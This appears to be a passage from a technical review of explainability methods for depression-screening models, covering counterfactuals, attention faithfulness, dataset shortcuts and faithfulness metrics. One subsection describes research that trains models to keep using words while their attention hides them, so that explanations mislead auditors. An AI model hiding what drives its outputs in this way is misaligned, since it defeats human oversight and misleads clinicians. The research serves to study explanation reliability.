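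In *Detecting and explaining postpartum depression in real-time with generative artificial intelligence* (2025), the model gave one mother an 84% probability of postpartum depression. To reverse the prediction, the program changed her answers about bonding with the baby, irritability, appetite and sleep, and also moved her from the 30–35 age band to 35–40. Recovery could explain the new answers but not the new age band.

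*Clinical outcome prediction under hypothetical interventions* (2022) proposes measuring a counterfactual's plausibility by grouping similar patients and counting how many in the group have the altered combination of features. If nobody has it, the counterfactual is impossible for that group.

For medical text, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also requires that changes to the input move the output in a clinically sensible direction. The Twitter model in which "rarely" feeling low signaled depression would fail this test because, according to its counterfactuals, many users would no longer be classified as depressed if they felt sad more often.

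*Beyond Accuracy* also distinguishes a valid counterfactual from a faithful explanation. A language model may correctly identify a finding that would change its diagnosis, yet justify its current diagnosis with facts that did not influence it. Rerunning the model with that finding changed checks only the counterfactual.

### Seven ways to reach nine

Suppose a patient fills in the PHQ-9 as follows:

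| Item | Score |
|---|---|
| Loss of interest | 2 |
| Low mood | 2 |
| Sleep | 1 |
| Fatigue | 1 |
| Appetite | 2 |
| Self-worth | 1 |
| Concentration | 1 |
| Psychomotor change | 0 |
| Self-harm | 0 |

The total is 10, so the screen is positive. Lowering any one of the seven non-zero items by a point gives 9, which is negative, so the seven counterfactuals are equally small and correct. If a program prints only the one about sleep, a reader will probably conclude that sleep mattered most, though it added no more to the total than fatigue and less than appetite.

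Which of the seven the clinician should prefer depends on her purpose. If she wants to check the screening result, she should start with the score that has the weakest evidence, such as a 1 for concentration based on a single remark about a boring film. If she is planning care, she needs to know which symptoms treatment could improve and what else would improve with them. The total score doesn't contain the information she needs for either purpose.

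The counterfactuals also depend on the choice of output. Under the PHQ-9's symptom-counting algorithm, the same patient is negative, because only three items reach "more than half the days". Sleep, fatigue, self-worth and concentration are each one point short of counting, as is self-harm, which counts at any frequency. Raising any two of these five items by one point each would give the required five symptoms, so there are ten equally small ways to make the result positive.

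When the total is higher, changing one item is not enough. A patient who scores 18, for example, has to lose nine points to fall below the cut-off, and changing one item can remove at most three. *From Sparse Representations to Behavioral Insights for Multimodal Depression Assessment* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model called BehavDep. Editing one behavioral concept rarely changed the model's classification, while editing several together consistently changed it from "depressive" to "normal". The paper concludes that the model responds to accumulated evidence rather than one dominant cue. This is a reasonable interpretation, but larger edits are more likely to cross any threshold, even if the edited profile does not resemble a real person.

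### Symptoms that change together

A program that looks for the smallest change tends to alter one symptom and hold the others fixed, but real symptoms often change together. Suppose a clinic has 200 patients who sleep badly nearly every day, and only six of them report no fatigue. A counterfactual that leaves the sleep score at 3 and lowers fatigue from 3 to 0 then describes 3% of the group. Lowering both scores would describe a more typical patient, but the program won't choose it because it counts as a bigger change.

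The model's output is also less reliable for rare combinations of symptoms. Its training data include almost nobody with severe insomnia and no fatigue, so its prediction for such a person is largely extrapolation from other patients. The counterfactual would still be correct about the model, since the output does change, but it might show only how the model behaves where it has little data.

### Changes to the text

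A counterfactual can change the text a model reads, the symptom scores it uses, or the calculations inside it. Changes to text are the easiest to read, because the clinician can compare two versions of the same account, but it is hard to change one symptom without altering anything else. Removing insomnia from "I haven't slept in weeks and I'm exhausted" leaves the exhaustion without its obvious cause, and a rewrite may also change the tone.

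Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, automate the rewriting and use the results to map how a large language model (LLM) reaches its answers:

1. The LLM classifies each text and proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, such as fever or sensitivity to light.
2. It rewrites the text to strengthen or weaken the link between one concept and one class. For example, it shortens "a strong headache that gets worse in the light" to remove the light sensitivity.
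3. The program accepts the rewrite if the chosen concept changed as intended and no more than one or two others changed. Otherwise the LLM tries again, up to five times.
4. Each accepted text becomes the starting point for the next edit, which produces a chain of counterfactuals. The program goes through the list of concepts 11 times.
5. A causal-discovery algorithm estimates a graph from all the texts, with arrows between concepts and from concepts to the prediction.

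The medical part of the study used 1,448 synthetic descriptions of patients with migraine, sinusitis or influenza. For each of three LLMs, the researchers tested how well a simple regression could predict the LLM's answer from the concepts with arrows pointing directly to the prediction in its graph. The regression was right 63% to 67% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Combinations that left out at least one of those concepts averaged 56% to 61%. The graphs therefore capture some of what the LLMs respond to.

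The rule for accepting rewrites is loose for this task. The LLMs proposed only four or five medical concepts, and the rule allows two besides the target to change, which is at least half of the rest. The same LLM writes each edit, labels its concepts and judges whether it succeeded, and Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors can carry over from one step to the next. The study's other data were film reviews and answers to Reddit questions. It used no psychiatric cases, and no clinician checked the rewritten descriptions.

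### Changes to the available evidence

*CDEG* (Counterfactual Diagnostic Evidence Graph; Dai, Meng and colleagues, 2026) changes which findings an LLM sees. It starts with LLMs that play the doctor, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. The researchers ran four attempts at each of 573 hospital cases and paired failed attempts with similar successful ones on the same case. They then looked for findings that might explain the difference and tested each by having another LLM, GPT-5.5, choose between the two diagnoses.

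- In the completion test, they add a finding that only the successful attempt collected to the failed attempt's evidence. GPT-5.5 should switch to the correct diagnosis.
- In the reappraisal test, they add nothing but draw attention to a finding that both attempts collected. Again, GPT-5.5 should switch to the correct diagnosis.
- In the blocking test, they add a finding that only the failed attempt collected to the successful attempt's evidence. GPT-5.5 should switch to the wrong diagnosis.

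For example, a model might diagnose depression in a failed attempt without checking for mania, but find a past manic episode in a successful attempt and diagnose bipolar disorder. The completion test would add the manic episode to the evidence from the failed attempt and check whether the preferred diagnosis changed.

A finding entered the graph only if the switch occurred regardless of which of the two diagnoses was listed first. Of 2,271 candidates, 692 passed. When an LLM works on a new case, the system uses the graph to suggest evidence to collect or reconsider.

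With the help of a graph built using counterfactual tests, Gemini 3 Flash Preview diagnosed 53.0% of 200 new hospital cases correctly, compared with 41.5% on its own. A graph built without the tests gave 43.5%, so the tests were responsible for most of the gain. Across four LLMs, the full graph raised accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points on the hospital cases and 8.9 on 107 cases adapted from medical exam questions. However, with the graph, the LLMs misdiagnosed an average of 17.7% of the hospital cases they had diagnosed correctly without it.

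These results show that the tests find diagnostically useful evidence. The tests are less able to explain a particular answer, because the LLM that took them was not the one playing the doctor. A finding that influences GPT-5.5's answer may not have influenced Gemini's. In the reappraisal test, an LLM may also change its answer simply because the prompt emphasizes something. Highlighting an irrelevant finding in the same way would measure that effect.

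Dai and colleagues report no separate results for psychiatric cases. GPT models selected the evidence and judged the diagnoses, and the paper describes no review by clinicians.

### Changes to symptom scores

A clinician can correct symptom scores by hand, and a program can search for score changes that would reverse the output. Qin, Chignell and colleagues (2025) did this search for antidepressants in *Explainable Counterfactual Reasoning in Depression Medication Selection at Multi-Levels (Personalized and Population)*. Their model takes the 17 items of the Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression, which a clinician scores, and predicts a drug class, either SSRIs, which act mainly on serotonin, or SNRIs, which act on serotonin and norepinephrine.

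For a patient with scores $x$, the basic search looks for altered scores $x'$ that minimize

$$L\big(f(x'),y_{\text{target}}\big)+\lambda\,\text{dist}(x',x)$$

The first term is small when the model $f$ predicts the other drug class, and the second is small when $x'$ stays close to $x$. Qin and colleagues treat every item score as a category and measure distance on these items as the share that change. Lowering an item from 2 to 0 therefore adds the same amount to the distance as lowering it from 2 to 1.

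To get a varied set of counterfactuals, they add a reward for diversity, the determinant of a matrix with entries $K_{ij}=1/(1+\text{dist}(x'_i,x'_j))$. For two counterfactuals at distance $d$, this is

$$\det K=1-\frac{1}{(1+d)^2}$$

It is 0 when they are identical and 0.75 when $d$ is 1. (The paper's text states the opposite, that similar counterfactuals give a larger value, but the formula works as intended.)

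In one example, the model predicts an SSRI. The researchers hold the anxiety score fixed because they assume anxiety can't change quickly. The program then finds that raising the scores for loss of appetite and difficulty falling asleep by 2 points each changes the prediction to an SNRI. Both items normally run from 0 to 2, so each symptom goes from absent to its maximum. That combination is possible, but it is a large change to the patient's symptoms.

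The data came from 1,468 participants in ten randomized trials supplied by the drug company Eli Lilly. In a randomized trial, chance assigns the drug, so a participant's baseline symptoms cannot have influenced the choice. This undermines the paper's claim to show how symptoms "causally influence" prescribing. Symptoms might still help predict which drug a participant received, for example because the trials recruited different patients and compared different drugs and doses.

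The drug labels are also misleading. For the main analysis, Qin and colleagues counted duloxetine and venlafaxine as SSRIs below certain doses, though both are sold as SNRIs. The resulting SSRI group had 1,121 participants, but only 398 had taken a drug sold as an SSRI, so at least 723 must have been taking an SNRI.

The reported accuracy of 85% is probably too high. The SNRI group had only 347 participants, so the researchers made the groups equal using SMOTE, which creates synthetic cases by blending similar real ones. Their test results cover 1,121 SNRI cases, so more than two thirds were synthetic, and synthetic cases can closely resemble the ones used for training. A model that always predicted an SSRI would have been right for 76% of the real participants.

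This study uses psychiatric data, and four of its eight authors work at a clinic for mood and anxiety disorders. They provided clinical background and helped interpret the results. The paper mentions that experts evaluated how realistic the counterfactuals are, but it doesn't report the number of experts, the procedure or the scores. It argues that the counterfactuals fit clinical priorities because depressed mood changed most often and weight loss least often, but this shows at most that they are plausible.

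### Changes inside the network

Chen, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Neurocircuitry-Inspired Hierarchical Graph Causal Attention Networks for Explainable Depression Identification*, apply a counterfactual to the model's own calculations. Their network, NH-GCAT, uses brain scans from 830 people with depression and 771 without. It groups brain regions into five circuits, including a reward circuit and the default mode network, which is active during self-focused thought. An attention layer then mixes the circuits' vectors, using a 5 × 5 matrix of weights $A$:

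$$H=AV,\qquad H_{\text{cf}}=IV=V,\qquad \text{effect}=f(H)-f(H_{\text{cf}})$$

Here $V$ holds the circuits' value vectors, and $f$ is the later layers that produce an output. The identity matrix $I$ has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so each circuit attends only to itself. If the default mode network has a value of 1, the reward circuit has a value of 3, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, attention gives the default mode network a new value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. With the identity matrix, its value stays at 1. The difference between the two outputs measures what this mixing contributed, and Chen, Yang and Wang call it the causal effect of interactions between circuits.

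This difference is a causal effect on the network's output. A clinician can't read it as a statement about a patient, because no patient has a brain whose circuits don't interact. The identity matrix doesn't simulate such a brain either, because earlier layers have already passed information between regions across the whole brain graph. The default mode network's value may therefore contain reward signals before the attention layer starts. A separate classifier makes the final diagnosis, so the diagnosis may not depend on this difference.

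The published circuit diagrams show attention weights averaged over each group, after the program has kept only the two strongest links per circuit. A link that narrowly misses the top two appears as 0, and the paper describes one such 0 as a "complete loss" of input to a circuit in depression. A clinician can't use these averages to determine what is happening in one patient's brain.

NH-GCAT was 73.8% accurate in cross-validation and 73.3% accurate at hospitals left out of training. Adding the counterfactual attention module raised the AUC by 1.1 percentage points, less than the AUC typically varies between test folds. The paper suggests that the circuit findings could guide brain stimulation, but it tests no treatment and reports no evaluation by clinicians.

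The four studies give clinicians very different things to dispute:

| Study | Psychiatric data | Clinicians' part | What a clinician can dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues | no | none reported | whether the rewritten text still describes a believable patient, and whether the changed detail should matter |
| Dai and colleagues | none reported separately | none reported | whether the finding is true of the patient, and which diagnosis it supports |
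| Qin and colleagues | yes, depression trials | co-authors; an expert check without details | each original score, and whether the altered scores could occur together |
| Chen, Yang and Wang | yes, scans of people with depression | none reported | the general theory of the circuits, but nothing she can observe in the patient |

### A change in the prediction and a change in the patient

A counterfactual measures $f(x')-f(x)$, the change in a model's output when its input changes. A treatment's effect on a patient is the difference between that patient's outcomes with and without the treatment. Nobody can observe both outcomes in one person, so researchers usually estimate the average difference by comparing groups, ideally in a randomized trial.

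In the PHQ-9 example, setting sleep to 0 lowers the total from 10 to 9. If a sleeping pill cures the insomnia but leaves the patient drowsy, the fatigue score rises by a point and the total stays at 10. If better sleep instead relieves the fatigue and the trouble concentrating, the total falls to 7. The counterfactual gives 9 in both cases because it holds the other answers fixed.

A change that lowers a model's predicted risk can be bad for the patient. A model trained on social media may treat "my antidepressant" as a sign of depression, so deleting the phrase would lower the predicted risk, but stopping the medication could make the patient worse. *Clinical outcome prediction under hypothetical interventions* makes the general point that a change is counterfactual with respect to the model, and the changed feature need not medically cause the outcome.

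Some psychiatric studies blur the distinction between changing a model's prediction and changing a patient's outcome. *Revealing the impact of psychiatric comorbidities on treatment outcome in early psychosis* alters which other disorders are listed in patients' records, examines how the predicted chance of remission changes, and describes this kind of reasoning as a way to understand causal relationships. But a second disorder may predict a poor outcome because it tends to accompany a longer or more severe illness, in which case treating it would not necessarily improve the patient's chances.

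Answering questions about treatment requires a model of what causes what in the patient. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019) uses a causal model of diseases and symptoms to estimate how many of a patient's symptoms would disappear if one disease were cured. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) uses records of cognitive behavioral therapy to model how depression severity changes from one step of therapy to the next. It then looks for small changes to the sequence of steps that might have led to a better course. For one patient, the best alternative avoided most of a period of worsening. These answers depend on the assumed causal models, and a clinician cannot confirm them by rerunning a classifier.

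The trials behind the antidepressant study also recorded symptoms after treatment, so researchers could have used them to address a treatment question more directly. Within a trial that compared an SSRI with an SNRI, they could ask whether participants with severe insomnia improved more on one drug than on the other. Qin and colleagues used only the baseline scores, so their counterfactuals contain no information about who got better.

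## Tests of whether attention shows what the model used

Suppose a depression model gives one interview segment a weight of 0.8 and another a weight of 0.2. At full weight, the first would add 0.1 to the depression score and the second would add 3.0. Their actual contributions are

$$0.8\times 0.1=0.08,\qquad 0.2\times 3.0=0.60$$

The score is 0.68, and most of it comes from the segment with the lower attention weight. A heat map of the weights would highlight the other segment.

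Deleting the first segment still changes the score, because the softmax then gives all the weight to the second segment and the score jumps to 3.0. Deleting the second segment lowers the score to 0.1. The heavily weighted first segment therefore adds almost nothing to the score but keeps it low by taking weight from the second. "What the model used" can mean a segment's contribution to the sum or the effect of removing it, and here the segments rank in opposite orders under the two meanings.

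*Order in the Court* (2021) lists several proposed fixes, including one that uses the size of each value vector as well as its attention weight. This fix would rank the second segment first in this example, but it doesn't help when an earlier layer has already mixed information between words. In "my husband has insomnia", the vector for "insomnia" may contain information from "husband", and a highlight on "insomnia" can't show how much came from "husband".

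### Shuffled and adversarial weights

A dispute began in 2019 over whether such problems are common enough to rule out attention as an explanation. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights are faithful, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested this on film reviews, news articles, tweets, hospital discharge summaries and several question-answering and inference tasks. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, so each word's vector can include information from all the other words.

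They first ranked the words of each text by attention and compared that ranking with two others. One was based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, and the other on how much the output changed when each word was deleted. Kendall's τ measures agreement between rankings and is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention's average τ was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with deletion. A τ of 0.37 means that two rankings agree on the order of roughly two thirds of word pairs, compared with half by chance.

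In a simpler network that processes each word separately, agreement between attention and gradients (τ) rose to about 0.65. Much of the mismatch therefore seems to come from mixing words before attention is applied. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words also add noise to τ, but noise alone would not explain why agreement was so much higher in the simpler network.

Next, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", yet the median change was only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. For the same review, the adversarial weights emphasized "was" instead of "waste", and the output stayed at 0.01.

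Results like these show that a prediction depends little on how the model distributes its attention, but not that the model relied on other words. Shuffling the attention weights doesn't change the value vectors. For example, if every segment of an interview would add between 2.9 and 3.1 to a score, changing the weights can't move the score by more than 0.2.

Diabetes was the clearest exception. When a discharge summary contained evidence of the disease, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a lot, and adversarial weights were hard to find. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words identify diabetes almost with certainty. Social media posts with self-reported diagnoses also contain such words, so attention may be most informative about a depression model when the model relies on a word like "diagnosed" as a shortcut.

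In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) also altered the attention weights of trained text classifiers. They reached a milder conclusion, that attention "noisily predicts" how important a component is but is not a reliable indicator of it.

### The reply to Jain and Wallace

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had disconnected the weights from the layers that compute them and had searched for new ones separately for each text. The average film review has 179 words and the model gives only one output for it, so, as one would expect, many sets of weights produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers one of several possible explanations, and that it isn't false just because another exists.

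They proposed four tests of their own, using the same kind of network on a subset of the same data.

The simplest test replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones. When Wiegreffe and Pinter did this, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes data and from 0.902 to 0.879 on film reviews, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of the news sets. They then dropped the news data, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The test can rule out attention as an explanation when equal weights work just as well. A drop in F1 shows that the learned weights matter, but not that a large weight means a large contribution.

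They also trained the network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary without an adversary. The weights were fairly stable on sentences from film reviews but varied a good deal on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, which makes the very different adversarial weights for those summaries less surprising.

For the third test, they trained a complete adversarial network to match the original's predictions on all the texts while using different attention weights. The training succeeded, and on film reviews one such network had an F1 of 0.906 with weights far from the original's. This is stronger evidence than a text-by-text search, because a real model produced the weights. However, the differences were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested.

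In the fourth test, a simple model that sees each word without its context has to use a fixed set of weights from elsewhere. The table gives its F1 with weights from four sources:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film reviews | Sentences from film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
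| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The original weights were better guides than equal weights on every data set. The adversarial weights did worse than equal weights on both kinds of film data, even though the adversarial network scored 0.905 on full reviews. The original weights therefore pick out words that help with the task and are not arbitrary.

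But a word can be useful to a second model without having driven the first one's prediction. Attention weights on "can't sleep" will help almost any depression model, even if the original network relied on something else. The fourth test therefore supports attention as a guide to relevant text more than as a faithful explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether someone wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that the adversarial networks should concern anyone who expects attention to provide a single faithful account.

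### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to keep using certain words while giving them almost no attention. They added a penalty to the ordinary training loss $L$:

$$L'=L-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_{i\in I}\alpha_i\Big)$$

Here $I$ is the set of words to hide, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 0.69λ if the hidden words receive half of the attention and about 0.001λ if they receive a thousandth.

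The cleanest experiment used biographies that the researchers had labeled male or female purely by their pronouns. A BiLSTM put 96.8% of its attention on the pronouns and was always right. When training penalized attention to the pronouns, their share fell below a millionth of a percent, but the network was still always right. A network trained without pronouns was only 63.3% accurate, so the penalized network must still have been using them.

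In the second experiment, the model had to predict whether a biography described a surgeon or another kind of physician. Pruthi and colleagues had removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons, which made gender a useful clue. The penalty cut the attention on gender words from 50.3% to 0.08%, and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. Three graduate students then looked at 50 highlighted predictions from each version. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with the original highlights and none with the altered ones, so the altered highlights misled them about gender. They still found the altered highlights fairly convincing, rating them 2.67 out of 4 for how well they captured what drove the predictions, compared with 3.00 for the originals.

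The networks still used the pronouns in two ways that the attention weights didn't show. The BiLSTM moved the pronouns' information into neighboring words before the attention layer, so it was still more than 99% accurate when the researchers set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero after training. A simpler network, which couldn't pass information between words, made the pronouns' vectors longer, which offset their small weights. As in the arithmetic at the start of this section, a weight of 0.01 on a value of 60 still contributes 0.6.

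Pruthi and colleagues built these models to mislead, so their results don't show that ordinary training has the same effect. But if a heat map shows that a depression model gives no weight to "diagnosed", an auditor still can't conclude that the model ignores the word.

### The dispute since then

Recent work on other kinds of text has not settled the question. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model told not to use a particular word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the model gave the mention of the forbidden word an average attention weight of 0.011 when it disobeyed and 0.012 when it obeyed. It gave the words "Do not" 0.006 either way. These averages could not distinguish obedience from failure, though averages can hide differences between the model's attention heads. The paper describes attention as a "routing" signal and cautions that it doesn't directly show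 whether the model used the information.

*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) takes a more favorable view of attention, presenting attention over the sentences of a court case as a partial explanation of a legal prediction. It checks this by removing the sentences with the most attention and running the model again. This directly tests whether the prediction depends on those sentences, but it supports the attention ranking only if removing other sentences changes the prediction less.

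### Uniform attention in a depression model

The SIGMA interview model provides evidence from depression screening itself. Its six cross-attention modules let transcript, audio and video draw on one another, and none of them belongs to a particular symptom. Tang and colleagues measured how concentrated the trained weights were by comparing their entropy with that of equal weights:

$$R=\frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\log\alpha_i}{\log n}$$

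The ratio is 0 when one utterance has all the weight and 1 when all $n$ have the same weight. For weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it is 0.72. In SIGMA, it was 1.000 for every cross-attention module in all five training runs. The median interview has 80 participant utterances, so each would have a weight of 0.0125. Tang and colleagues explain that the preceding layers produced small outputs and nothing rescaled the attention scores. This made the scores, and therefore the weights, nearly equal.

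They then replaced the cross-attention with attention inside each stream, keeping the number of layers and parameters the same. Agreement with the true scores, measured by CCC, fell from 0.766 to 0.762 for transcript and audio and from 0.762 to 0.760 for all three streams. For transcript and video it stayed at 0.763. These changes are much smaller than the variation between training runs, which was about 0.02, so exchanging information between the streams added nothing measurable. The experiment didn't test the separate self-attention layers within each stream, whose weights were less uniform.

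A heat map of SIGMA's cross-attention would be accurate but useless as an explanation, because every utterance would look equally important.

### Swapping one stream between participants

A permutation test gave a much clearer picture. Tang and colleagues shuffled one stream among the 56 test participants, so that the model might receive one person's transcript with another person's audio. They left the trained network unchanged and counted how many predicted totals changed:

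| Stream shuffled | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Audio | 0% |
| Video | 5% |
| Transcript | 81% to 82% |

The model therefore depended almost entirely on the transcript, although its cross-attention weights were uniform for all three streams. The test added up the most probable answer to each PHQ-8 item to get whole-number totals, so it would miss small shifts in the probabilities.

The training procedure also favored the transcript, because the researchers trained a text-only model first, froze its text encoder and then trained the rest of the network. The final model's totals correlated at 0.995 with those of the text-only model. The test is good evidence about this network and the audio and video features supplied with E-DAIC, but it doesn't show that a person's voice or face carries no sign of depression. It also doesn't show which parts of a transcript the model used, because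 it replaces the whole transcript at once.

### Interview length hidden in the padding

Audio-only and video-only models can score above chance on E-DAIC without learning anything from a voice or a face. Programs pad shorter interviews with zeros to give every interview in a batch the same length, so the amount of padding depends on an interview's original length. In SIGMA the common length is 203 utterances. An interview with 80 participant utterances gets 123 positions of padding, and one with 190 gets 13.

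A BiLSTM also reads each sequence backward, beginning with the padding. Its internal state keeps changing as it processes the zeros, so when it reaches the participant's last utterance, the state reflects how many zeros there were. The network then carries this information back to the first utterance. Programmers can prevent this by "packing" the sequences, which marks where each interview ends.

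The number of utterances alone predicts E-DAIC scores with a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 0.141. Audio-only and video-only models reached a CCC of about 0.2 when they processed the padding, but only 0.002 and 0.016 when packing excluded it. Tang and colleagues suggest that this error may partly explain some earlier results from audio or video alone.

The problem also affects explanations. If a network has carried interview length into the vector for an utterance about poor sleep, a heat map may highlight that utterance because the vector encodes interview length, and a reader would have no reason to doubt the clinical interpretation. Shuffling the attention weights wouldn't reveal the source of the information, but retraining with packed sequences would.

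### Questions that give away the answer

Another shortcut comes from the interviewer. In DAIC-WOZ, a human operator controlled the virtual interviewer, Ellie, who had 191 possible prompts. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained models on the participant's words alone and on Ellie's words alone. They used Longformer, a language model for long documents, and a graph network that connects interviews with the words in them. The table gives F1, averaged over depressed and control participants, on 35 evaluation interviews:

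| Text | Longformer | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Participant only | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Interviewer only | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Both models must indicate depression | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Both networks identified depression better from Ellie's prompts than from the participants' answers. Most of the evidence was in the second half of the interviews, when Ellie asked about past mental health problems. Longformer scored 0.84 using only the second half of her prompts and 0.60 using only the first.

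In one interview, the graph network relied on four of Ellie's questions and ignored "Have you been diagnosed with depression?" Ellie may ask anyone that question, but participants who say yes get follow-up questions, such as whether they still go to therapy, and the wording of these reveals the earlier answer. Treatment history is relevant to depression, but a model that detects it this way may not learn anything about symptoms, and it could fail with an interviewer who follows a different script.

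Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, repeated the comparison on more data. The interviewer's words helped most on ANDROIDS, a set of interviews with 116 Italian speakers, where Longformer scored 0.98 with the interviewer's words and 0.79 with the participants'. On the held-out test interviews of DAIC-WOZ, however, Longformer did worse with the interviewer's words (0.53) than with the participants' (0.68), while the graph network did slightly better with the interviewer's (0.62 against 0.59).

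Those scores are far below the graph network's 0.88 and 0.85 on the evaluation interviews. The researchers had also used those interviews to choose the best settings, so the original advantage was probably inflated. Prompts can still be a powerful shortcut, though. On the E-DAIC test set, Longformer again did better with the interviewer's words, at 0.56 compared with 0.40.

SIGMA showed the opposite pattern. When Tang and colleagues restored the interviewer turns they had removed, CCC fell by between 0.027 and 0.089 for the models that used transcripts. The two findings may be compatible, because the official E-DAIC transcripts are meant to contain only the participant's side. The restored turns made up a median of 8% of each transcript and may have been stray fragments rather than a full set of prompts.

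Training on one speaker at a time shows what information each speaker's words contain, but not which speaker's words a model uses when it has both. Attention could help if the weight fell on "Do you still go to therapy now?", since a reader would notice that the model was relying on the interviewer's question. But if an earlier layer has combined information from different turns, the weight might fall on the participant's "yes" instead. Swapping the interviewer's prompts between interviews, without retraining the model, would directly test whether it depends on them.

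### Whether a symptom label solves the problem

When each symptom has its own attention, readers know which score the weights feed into. In Nerella and Yarra's speech model, for example, the sleep weights affect only the sleep score. But as in the first example in this section, a segment with a weight of 0.8 can still contribute less to that score than one with a weight of 0.2.

Symptom labels also leave many sets of weights possible. Suppose three segments have values of 0, 1 and 2 for sleep, and the correct score is 1.4:

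$$0.2\times0+0.2\times1+0.6\times2=1.4$$

$$0\times0+0.6\times1+0.4\times2=1.4$$

The first set of weights emphasizes the third segment and the second set emphasizes the middle one, but both fit the training label. An interview with $n$ segments has $n-1$ weights that can vary freely and only one sleep score to match. Labels for the other seven symptoms add seven scores but also seven sets of weights, so the weights for each symptom can vary as freely as before. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply still applies, since the model produces only one of the sets that fit the label, but fitting the label doesn't ensure that this is the set a clinician would expect.

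Word mixing is a smaller problem for some of these designs. Nerella and Yarra's speech features describe each segment separately, so a segment's vector should contain little from the rest of the interview. On Jain and Wallace's classification tasks, attention agreed much more closely with gradients in networks that kept words separate (average τ of 0.65 to 0.81) than in the BiLSTM (0.08 to 0.47). This is a good reason to expect more from such designs, but the benefit comes from the encoder and would be the same without symptom names.

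Developers could also train the weights to fall on passages that experts have marked. That would make the heat maps more plausible, but it could also make them a less reliable guide to what the model used. Pruthi and colleagues' penalty shows that a network can meet a constraint on its weights while still using other information. For example, a sleep query trained to highlight "can't sleep" might do so while its score still depends mostly on mentions of low mood.

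Symptom-specific attention therefore needs the same tests as any other attention, plus one more. Replacing the sleep weights with equal ones would show whether the sleep score needs them. In *EmoTrack*, replacing the eight learned queries with a plain average made no clear difference. The additional test is to compute the sleep score with the appetite weights. If the score is just as accurate, the attention may be locating passages about distress in general, and a clinician could not learn what the model used from the "sleep" label on the heat map.

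## Comparisons with post-hoc explanations

A symptom-based model's attention and a post-hoc method such as SHAP can both rank the passages of an interview by importance. Researchers could compare them fairly by taking both rankings from the same trained model, deleting the top passages in each, and measuring which deletions change the prediction more. Searches of preprints up to late 2026 found no study that tested symptom-aligned explanations against LIME, SHAP or gradients in this way, for depression or any other mental disorder. The searches did not cover clinical journals, so such a study may still exist.

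*Toward explainable AI (XAI) for mental health detection based on language behavior* (Kerz, Zanwar and colleagues, 2023) is the closest study found. It applied LIME and an attention-based method to the same models for five conditions, including depression. Neither method was tied to symptoms, and the study compared the kinds of words each method highlighted but not how faithful the highlights were. Most of the evidence on faithfulness therefore comes from other text-classification tasks.

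### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Recent tests mostly use two measures, which the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes as widely adopted. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a model gives its prediction for text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that an explanation highlights. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(r)$$

where $x\setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted words. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the words that mattered takes away much of the model's confidence. It should have low sufficiency, because those words alone nearly reproduce the prediction.

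In an earlier example, the model gave the post "Diagnosed last year. I can't sleep and I hate myself" a 93% probability of depression. Deleting the two symptom phrases lowered this to 91%, and deleting "diagnosed" lowered it to 20%. Suppose the model gives 18% for the symptom phrases alone and 90% for "diagnosed" alone.

| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "can't sleep", "hate myself" | 0.93 − 0.91 = 0.02 | 0.93 − 0.18 = 0.75 |
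| "diagnosed" | 0.93 − 0.20 = 0.73 | 0.93 − 0.90 = 0.03 |

Both measures favor the word "diagnosed", and they also tend to favor longer highlights. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) notes that comprehensiveness rises with the share of words removed, while sufficiency falls. Researchers therefore fix the share or average over several shares. For instance, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of words, and averages LIME and SHAP over three runs because both methods involve randomness.

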